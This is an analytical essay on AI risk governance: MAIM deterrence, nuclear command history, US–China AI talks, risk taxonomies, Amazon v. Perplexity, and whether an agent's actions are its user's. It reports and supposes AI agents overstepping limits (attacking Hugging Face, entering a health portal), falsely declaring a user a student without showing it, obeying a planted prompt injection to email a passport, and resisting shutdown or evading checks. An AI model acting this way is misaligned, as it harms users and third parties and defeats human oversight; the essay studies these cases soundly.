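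MAIM works in roughly this way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, and threaten sabotage before it produces a superintelligence. They say a superintelligence "would not be a mere tool" and might escape the control of the country that built it. A threat to retaliate for what it did would then come too late.

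The punishment may be much milder than 100, though. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it. Put into the same sort of invented numbers, suppose the finished project is worth 10 and sabotage costs the government only the 2 that it has already spent. With a 0.3 chance of sabotage, the project's expected value is

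0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4

The government might as well try. It would be deterred only if the chance of sabotage exceeded 10/12, or about 83 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a determined country towards less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. They also stress that MAIM relies on preemption, while mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Bombing an enrichment plant stops it from producing uranium even if Iran's leaders still want to continue. In the same way, sabotage could stop an AI project that threats had failed to deter, unless the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

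MAIM therefore depends largely on whether rivals can detect a project and stop it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this would be harder than MAIM assumes. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks automated AI research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

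On balance, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deals better than a threat of retaliation with AI systems that could act without a state's decision, because it applies the threat during development, while people are still making the decisions. It also creates a new risk, since a government might misread a rival's data centre and attack a project that was never going to produce a superintelligence.

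### Who controlled the bomb?

These comparisons assume that governments firmly control nuclear weapons. Governments gained that control only after much work, and it has never been complete. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described an "always/never" problem: leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one demand often make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one whose superiors died before sending the code.

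In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. Some American weapons in Europe sat on allied bases with little to stop the allies from taking them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered that the weapons in Europe be fitted with permissive action links, which are built-in locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code.

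The armed forces did not welcome every such lock, because they feared it would fail in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this. American submarines had no such locks on their missiles during the Cold War, so the president's control depended on the crews following orders.

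A launch order can also be based on bad information. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not launch anything himself, but his report would have gone to people who could. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. If his superiors had launched in response, a state would still have decided on use, but because of a machine's error.

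The Soviet Union later built a system that came closer to acting alone. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, the decision to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

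Even that version could have deterred an American attack if the Soviet government had not kept Perimeter secret. Automatic retaliation raises *p*, the chance that an attacker will suffer for attacking, and the threat requires only the attacker to make a choice. Deterrence therefore holds up better when retaliation is automatic than when attack is.

The nuclear record suggests that states can do a lot to keep humans in control of decisions, but it is a poor guide to how hard this will be with AI. Petrov had to overrule a faulty instrument. Kennedy's locks had to stop people without the code, but not the bombs themselves, because a bomb can't search for its own code. A lock on an AI system might also have to stop the system from unlocking itself.

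In a 2024 study that Hatz also reviews, Ding considered whether countries could share such "Permissive Action Links for AI". The United States discussed nuclear safety with the Soviet Union and later with Russia and China, but the more complex the technology, the more each side had to reveal about its own weapons to help the other. Ding concluded that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

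### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They would have had no reason to do this if states were bound to make that decision anyway. The statement promises that states will keep making it, as has long been assumed. It is short, sets up no inspections, and applies only to nuclear weapons.

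The two governments had already held official talks on AI itself, in Geneva in May 2024. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in early November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

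Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes an interview after the meeting in which Bessent said both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, but the Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

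Even on Bessent's account, the agreement leaves out a great deal. A person could still approve an operation and let autonomous weapons pick the individual targets. The rule also would not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no army had launched them.

The incident channel is better suited to such cases because its use does not depend on anyone having ordered the attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency forces them to.

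The line will be little use if the government that should call doesn't know what has happened. Triolo says that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then have to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would have excluded the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents were using before they attacked Hugging Face.

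## Does dividing AI risk into misuse and accident presuppose passive artifacts?

If an AI agent attacks a power station abroad, both governments will want to know whether somebody ordered the attack or it was an accident. Much writing on AI risk starts with the same division between misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called it a prevailing approach in the field.

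In their account, misuse means people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car crashes because it misinterprets its surroundings.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing AI risk into misuse and accident missed harms that arise from the situation people are in, and they used the term "structural perspective" for an approach that considers these harms. On one account of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and spread the war. Historians still debate this account, but if it is true, the railways did harm even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might similarly help one country to track another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country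 would then be under pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system failed or took part in the fighting.

They explained the difference by asking whose behaviour would have to change. People try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, and to prevent accidents by making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, changing one "agent" could greatly reduce the chance of harm, whereas a structural risk would stay much the same whichever single agent changed. Both agents are people, and the AI system appears only as the thing that one of them uses and the other builds.

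### Does "unintended" leave room for a system's own aim?

This suggests an argument that the division takes passivity for granted:

> Harm from AI is either misuse by a person with a bad aim or an accident caused by a person's mistake. So no harm from AI comes from the system's own aims.

The division into misuse and accident works well for guns, because a shooting is either deliberate or accidental and the gun has no aims to consider. Anyone who applies the same division to AI may also fail to consider what the system was trying to do.

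A defender of the division can reply that it is a matter of logic, since either a person intended the harm or no person did, whatever the system is like. One could divide all violent deaths in the same way. A death caused by a tiger would count as one that no human intended, but classifying it that way does not require believing that tigers have no aims.

This argument succeeds as a defence of the definitions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident by the system's unintended behaviour, which includes pursuing an aim nobody gave it. Their two definitions don't cover every harm, as the railways show, but the harms they miss come from technology that works as intended rather than from technology with aims.

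The tiger example also shows the limits of the reply. A village could record the death as an accident, alongside falls and drownings, without making a logical error. But it might then respond with a precaution suited to falls, such as a handrail, which would not protect anyone from a tiger.

### Three events

Consider how the pair applies to three events:

- A fraudster orders an AI system to write phishing messages.
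- A self-driving car misreads a road and hits a barrier.
- An AI agent with a legitimate task deliberately attacks an outside company in order to complete it, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

"Deliberately" here means only that the agent chose the attack because it would help reach the goal. The fraudster's messages are misuse and the car's collision is an accident. The agent's attack can't be misuse, because the person who set the task intended nothing wrong, so it has to be an accident too.

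Classifying the event as an accident is correct in one important respect, because the company, or a foreign government, learns from it that no person was attacking. But the classification also puts the agent in the same category as the car, although the two events came about in very different ways. The car would have driven over the same spot and hit nothing if the barrier had stood somewhere else, whereas the agent might have looked for another company with suitable systems if the first had been offline.

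The word "accident" can also mislead an investigator. After a car crash, she asks what failed, such as the camera or the software that finds the edge of the road. In the agent's attack, nothing may have failed in this sense. The agent looked for a weak point, found one and used it, and it may have recognised that the company was out of bounds, as OpenAI's agents often did. She would learn more by asking what goal the attack served, how the agent came to have that goal, and what else it might do to reach it.

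### Remedies that treat the agent like the car

Even if the definitions of misuse and accident don't assume that AI systems are passive, the remedies people attach to them might. Some remedies for accidents don't need that assumption. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people who work on accidents emphasise making systems interpretable, so that humans have some insight into how they behave. This would help as much when a system has an unwanted aim as when it misreads a road.

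Other remedies work only for the car. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "mistakes" for harm that a system causes without knowing it. Because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, a major part of the remedy is to make the system more capable. A car with better vision misreads fewer roads. But making an agent more capable also makes it better at attacking a company, if it is ready to do so. There is also some evidence that greater ability makes unwanted aims more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites early findings that more capable systems are more likely to discover bad behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

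Adding more checks, a standard method in safety engineering, has a similar weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two independent checks each miss one dangerous action in a hundred. When the car misreads a road, the chance that both checks miss the error is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If a check catches the error, the car doesn't look for another way to crash. An agent that still needs the company's files may try something else. If it makes 10,000 attempts, each with the same small chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is

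1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A real agent might do better than this because it could learn from each failure. The engineer's estimate of one in 10,000 was right for a single action, but using it to judge how safe the company was meant assuming that a blocked system would stop trying.

Remedies for an unwanted aim can also conflict with remedies for misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what the fraudster wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they also recommend measures that don't depend on the system having good aims, such as controls on what it can do and good governance.

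So some of the remedies presuppose passive artifacts, but the definitions of misuse and accident do not. It is not a mistake to call the agent's attack an accident, as long as one does not then treat it like the car crash.

### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the division for a different reason in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) Without regulation, he expects companies to deploy dangerous systems recklessly, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. He thinks "misuse" is the wrong word for the resulting disaster because it suggests a villain who wanted it, and almost nobody does. "Accident" is also misleading, in his view, because it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the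 disaster, which excuses people who should have known better and in some cases did.

Rohin Shah, who was lead author on the later DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone when the subject is a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people who blame the developers will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

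Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, also thought that people can be to blame for accidents. He cited the president's commission on Three Mile Island, which called the nuclear disaster an "accident" and still assigned plenty of blame. He wanted to keep some way of saying that an AI system might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that. In his experience, newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have wanted it, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

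However, Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse are a poor pair. He imagined two countries that each use an advanced AI system to win a war, with the result that the two systems kill everyone. He did not want to call this misuse, and it wasn't an accident by his definition either, because each system was doing what its designers had asked. He still saw a fairly clear distinction between a system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger doubted even this, since it would be odd to say that the designers intended everyone to die. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications.

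Krueger is right that "accident" poorly describes what a reckless company does. But on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording, the case seems to count as both misuse and accident rather than neither. Knowingly releasing a dangerous system is plausibly an unethical use of AI, and the harm comes from a system behaving in a way nobody intended.

One of their examples is mixed in this way. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

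*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a perspective on any risk rather than a separate category. Its example is the Uber crash, which was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. A comment below the post offers a finer scale, taken from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (which the person had no reason to foresee). Engineers who switch off an emergency brake would fall somewhere in the middle.

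This scale describes people more accurately than the words "misuse" and "accident" do, but it still describes only people. A company can be reckless with a chemical plant, which is passive in most respects, so Krueger's objection would stand even if every AI system were passive too. The difference between AI and older technologies came up only briefly in the discussion of his post. One commenter defended the two terms by arguing that killing someone with a real gun mistaken for a prop is an accident, a school shooting is misuse, and each needs different measures. Krueger answered that AI is "highly non-analogous with guns". The commenter agreed, especially for AI systems that pursue outcomes and don't behave like tools.

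### Schemes with a place for the system's aims

Some researchers have tried to give such systems a category of their own. In an early attempt, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted dangerous systems by cause and by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment. The external causes are people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, and the environment, as when a cosmic ray changes one bit in a computer's memory. The internal causes are changes that a system makes to itself. This leaves only a narrow place for a system's own aims. Yampolskiy listed misaligned goals under mistakes, along with ordinary bugs and a system that kills people to protect itself. The agent that attacks a company would belong there too, unless it had first modified itself.

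*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks differently. It matches four sources of catastrophe to four kinds of cause: malicious use is intentional, AI races are structural, organisational failures are accidental, and "rogue AIs" are internal. A rogue AI might arise when a system exploits a flawed measure of success or when its goals drift over time. The scheme therefore classes a system with harmful aims separately from accidents, whether or not the system has modified itself, but it still uses "intentional" only for people.

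Shah and colleagues at DeepMind came closer to treating the system as a source of intent. They divide AI risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment occurs when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They separate it from misuse by "which actor has bad intent", and they label its driver "The AI is an adversary".

Here, a system causes harm "knowingly" if it could in principle predict the cause of the harm, which requires the cause to be present in the system or its training. The word does not imply a mind. Suppose a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it where he is. This is a mistake, because the cause of the harm lies outside the system. The clerk's AI agent also made a mistake when it deleted the customer records, since nothing it had seen showed what was in the folder. OpenAI's agents were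 misaligned, because many of them had acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

But the definition covers more than adversaries. A program that unfairly rejects loan applications from a minority group counts as misaligned, because the bias is inside it. Such a program need not have any goal, and it won't look for another way to reject people if someone corrects it. So a regulator can't tell whether a system is passive just from hearing that it is misaligned. The remedies Shah and colleagues propose are better suited to systems that aren't passive. They recommend treating the AI system like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does, in case training has failed to give it the right goals.

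*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), avoids the problem because it classifies who or what caused a risk separately from whether the risk was intentional. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks extracted from existing frameworks in 74 documents. A risk is coded as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether a human or an AI system is pursuing it. The agent's attack on the company and the car's collision would both be coded as caused by AI, but only the attack would be coded as intentional.

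Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could code, 42 per cent were caused by AI, 38 per cent by humans, and the rest by both or by something unclear. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent, and the rest were unspecified. These figures measure what the frameworks describe, not how often the harms occur. They also don't show how many risks were both caused by AI and intentional, which could be anything from zero to 35 per cent. The researchers admit that choosing between human and AI is too simple for many risks, which come from the two interacting.

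Bengio and colleagues, whose advisers included nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, offer the most official of these schemes, but it is one of the least clear on this point. They sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, under malfunctions. Yet they say that misaligned systems have goals that conflict with what people intended, and might conceal their actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals. "Malfunction" is an odd term for this behaviour, since a system would have to work rather well to carry it out. The same chapter also covers systems that someone has directed to undermine human control, which sounds more like malicious use.

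Bengio and colleagues also restrict loss of control to severe cases, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The attack on Hugging Face ended within days, so under this definition it would count as a reliability problem, like chatbots inventing legal precedents.

The table shows where each scheme would put the three events, going by its definitions.

| Scheme | Fraudster | Car | Agent | Is the system a possible source of intent? |
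|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Not as a category |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose | By mistake | By mistake, unless it had modified itself | Only if it modifies itself |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Malicious use | Accidental cause | Rogue AI | Yes, but called "internal" |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake | Misalignment | Yes |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | AI, unintentional | AI, intentional | Yes |
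| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction | In the text, not in the categories |

A defender of the two older categories could call the extra ones unnecessary, because an unwanted aim always results from a human mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The researchers had not meant to teach the agent to go there, and they could have prevented this by moving the coin during training. Similarly, an engineer could have prevented the attack on the company by rewarding something else.

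This is a fair account of how the aim arose, and it helps decide who should answer for the harm. It is less useful once the agent is running. Wherever the aim came from, an agent that is blocked from pursuing it one way may try another, so the other ways still need to be checked.

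## If a prompt supplies the goal, is the agent's action the user's own?

Someone who still wants to treat AI agents as tools can accept that an agent pursues a goal but reply that the goal belongs to the user, since the agent had no aim until a person typed a prompt. According to this extension view, an agent carries out its user's will as a cane or a calculator does. A blind man who finds the kerb with his cane has found it himself, and a shopkeeper who totals a bill on a calculator has totalled it herself. Likewise, if an agent buys batteries because its user asked for them, the user has bought them.

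If every action of an AI agent is really the action of whoever prompted it, a human is still responsible for what the agent does, as Danaher thought was the case with earlier technologies. Laws that deter or punish the users of knives and guns could then work for AI agents with few changes.

### Otto's notebook and Nyholm's collaborators

Some philosophers defend the idea that a tool can be part of a person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. It matters to their argument that he always carries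 the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. They also suggest that he should have consciously accepted each entry at some point, but are unsure whether this is necessary.

An AI agent on a phone could be as portable, as easy to consult and as trusted as Otto's notebook. It is harder for the agent to meet the condition that the user accepted its contents in the past. If a prankster altered the address in the notebook, Otto would trust the false entry as much as the others, even though he never accepted it. Many of an agent's steps are like that entry, because the user never considered them. Clark and Chalmers were also explaining what a person believes, and showing that a person *did* something takes a further argument.

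In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm considered cases closer to an AI agent. He argued that self-driving cars and military robots have a limited kind of agency, because they pursue goals in one domain, within rules, while people supervise them and can stop them. He described this as a collaboration in which the human is in charge, like a manager or a commander, and concluded that people should bear the responsibility. Under the extension view, people are also responsible, but because the technology is part of them, whereas a commander is responsible for a patrol because she ordered and supervised it.

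Nyholm suggests finding the responsible person by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows and who understands how it works. For a cane, the answer to all four questions is the same person. An AI agent may follow its user's preferences, but the company that runs it may see more of what it does, and the company that trained the model may understand it better than either of them.

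### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American lawsuit has tested a version of the extension view. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its online store. When Perplexity did not comply, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against computer hacking, and a similar California law. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) places Perplexity's decision not to use a "user-agent string" at the core of the dispute. This label would have shown Amazon that an AI agent was active and allowed Amazon to block it.

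In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge extended a principle from an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, that a platform can shut out a third party even if its users consent to the access. A customer's permission therefore could not replace Amazon's. This treats the company behind the agent as accessing the accounts itself, separately from the customer. An appeals court suspended the order the same month while it considered the case.

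Perplexity argued in its opening brief that an agent directed to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person who visits the site with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by the investor website Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

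On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the district court's order. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The judges reasoned roughly as follows:

1. To "access" a computer is to enter it.
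2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.
3. The user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not.
4. If the statute is ambiguous, courts should read it in favour of the accused, especially when the other reading could make criminals of ordinary users.

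The third step needs more than the fact that the Assistant is not a person. The statute's "whoever" includes companies, so the Assistant could have been Perplexity's tool rather than the user's. The judges therefore looked at how it works. According to the opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The requests to Amazon came from the browser on the user's computer.

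Perplexity supplied the instructions for navigating, but the requests came from the user's machine, and the court relied on that to decide who had "access". The ruling does not show that the user chose what happened on the computers being accessed, though it may well be the right reading of a law about entering computers. If the browser had run on Perplexity's machines, the court might have reached a different answer, even though the customer could have typed the same words and received the same parcel. The law firm Shumaker notes that the judges declined to decide whether other facts could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to "gain entry" itself.

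The ruling also uses "tool" broadly, for anything that helps a person and is not itself a person. A dog that fetches the neighbour's newspaper is not a person under the statute either, although it has goals. The court said that the Assistant appeared to do more than passive data collection, unlike a browser extension in an earlier case that only collected data Meta had already sent to its users. An AI agent can therefore be a tool under the CFAA without being passive.

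### How narrow the ruling is

The judges limited their decision, writing in another passage McCarthy quotes, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They ruled only on "access" under these statutes and on the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law (civil wrongs). They were also deciding only whether Amazon's chance of winning was high enough to justify an order before trial.

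The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity, welcomed the ruling because, in its view, users operate the tool and Perplexity does not. But in comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue users instead, if they are the ones who accessed Amazon. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

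Amazon soon did so with another agent. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". This fits the extension view, since Amazon is holding customers to their own contract for what the agent does. But an Amazon spokesperson also compared such agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. That comparison fits the view less well, because these are separate businesses that deal with a restaurant or an airline on a customer's behalf, not extensions of the customer.

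On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear its case against Perplexity, according to FindLaw, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). A claim of that kind can be decided without deciding whose action the Assistant's is. By 1 December the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). Under the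 August ruling, it would matter if the assistant reached Amazon from a phone by a different route.

### The devoted butler

The extension view relies on the user having supplied the goal, but people give one another goals all the time. When an employer asks an employee to find a cheaper paper supplier, she adopts that goal only because he asked. She is still a separate agent, and the calls she makes to suppliers are her own actions.

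A defender of the view can reply that the colleague has other aims, such as getting paid and going home on time, and that she could refuse, whereas an AI agent has only the aim in its prompt. But a butler could be so devoted that he wants only what his master tells him to want. If his master asks for a good seat at the opera and the butler bribes an usher to get one, the bribe is the butler's choice and not his master's, even though the butler has no purpose of his own in offering it.

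A cane is an extension of the blind man because his hand determines where it goes and he can feel what it touches, not because it has no goals until he picks it up. The calculator follows a rule that the shopkeeper knows and wants it to follow. An AI agent that receives a goal and works out the steps is more like the butler. Like a chess engine, it is inert until prompted, but that is little evidence about who selects the steps during the run.

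### What else shapes a single request

A user's prompt is also only one of the things that determine what an agent does. Suppose Maya, a teacher, uses an AI agent to arrange a trip. She types that she needs to be in Lisbon by Friday evening for a conference, with a flight and a hotel for under £400. The agent can use a web browser, her email and her saved payment card. Its behaviour depends on several layers:

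- **Training.** The company that developed the model may have trained it to keep trying when a task is difficult.
- **The developer's instructions.** These are standing rules for every use of the model, such as a ban on buying weapons.
- **The operator's instructions.** The operator is the business that built the booking service on the model. It might tell the model to show its partner hotels first.
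- **The user's prompt.** Maya supplied a destination, a deadline and a budget.
- **Instrumental subgoals.** To meet the budget, the agent may adopt the aim of finding a discount.
- **Text planted by third parties.** A web page can contain instructions that its author hopes an AI agent will follow.

Maya wrote one of these and has probably seen none of the others. If the agent books her a partner hotel, it is booking a hotel because she asked for one, but it may have picked that hotel because of the operator's instruction. Similarly, Comet's users chose to shop at Amazon, but Perplexity decided that the Assistant would not identify itself there.

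Since web pages go into the same prompt as instructions, a sentence planted on a hotel's page can influence the next command much as a sentence from Maya can. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Amazon (2025), in its October cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to it, including one about "CometJacking", an attack that takes over the browser's assistant to steal data. Amazon had an interest in making Comet look unsafe, but prompt injection is not unique to Comet.

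The operator's instruction helps determine which hotel the agent picks, and it can do so against Maya's interests without her noticing. A defender might answer that a hammer has layers too, since its maker chose its weight and balance, but those choices affect every blow without determining which nail the user hits.

### One booking, four outcomes

We can use three criteria to test whether an action is Maya's own. The first is foresight, meaning that she could have expected an action of this kind when she typed the request. The second is endorsement, meaning that she approves of the action once she understands it. The third is ability to intervene, meaning that she had both the information and the time to stop it. In this example, the software shows her the itinerary and total price and waits for her approval before it pays, but takes all other steps without asking.

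In the simplest outcome, the agent finds a direct flight and a hotel near the conference for £380, and Maya approves. She could not have named the flight in advance, but she expected something like it. This outcome meets all three criteria, and the extension view describes it well, since Maya has booked a trip with an agent that saved her an hour.

In another outcome, every direct flight is too expensive, so the agent proposes a flight to Porto and a train to Lisbon that arrives in time. Maya hadn't thought of this, but she is delighted and approves the plan while she can still reject it, which makes the booking hers. If the agent had bought the tickets without asking, she would have been just as pleased, but her approval would have come too late to guide the booking. Another user who gets sick on trains might have typed the same words, received the same tickets and been furious, so a booking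 made without Maya's approval matches her will partly by luck.

In a worse outcome, the agent finds a cheaper fare for students and ticks a box declaring that Maya is one. The total falls to £390. The approval screen shows the flight, the hotel and the price but doesn't mention the declaration, and she approves. She would have forbidden the lie if asked. She might have known that agents sometimes cut corners, but she had no particular reason to expect this. Her power to intervene was nearly useless because she didn't know what she was approving. The person in the partially observable off-switch game had the same difficulty when she couldn't see which version of the code her assistant would run.

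In the last outcome, a hotel-comparison page contains hidden white-on-white text telling AI agents to email a copy of the traveller's passport to an address for "verification". The agent finds a scan in Maya's email and sends it. She did not foresee or endorse this, and the software gave her no chance to stop it because it involved no payment. The false declaration at least served her budget, but sending the passport served no aim of hers. Likewise, if a stranger grabs a blind man's cane and knocks over a vase with it, nobody thinks the blind man broke the vase.

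| Outcome | Foresight | Endorsement | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight and nearby hotel | Yes, in kind | Yes | Yes |
| Flight to Porto and train | No | Yes | Yes, if the software waits |
| False declaration for a student fare | Only as a vague risk | No | In name only |
| Passport sent to a stranger | Only as a vague risk | No | No |

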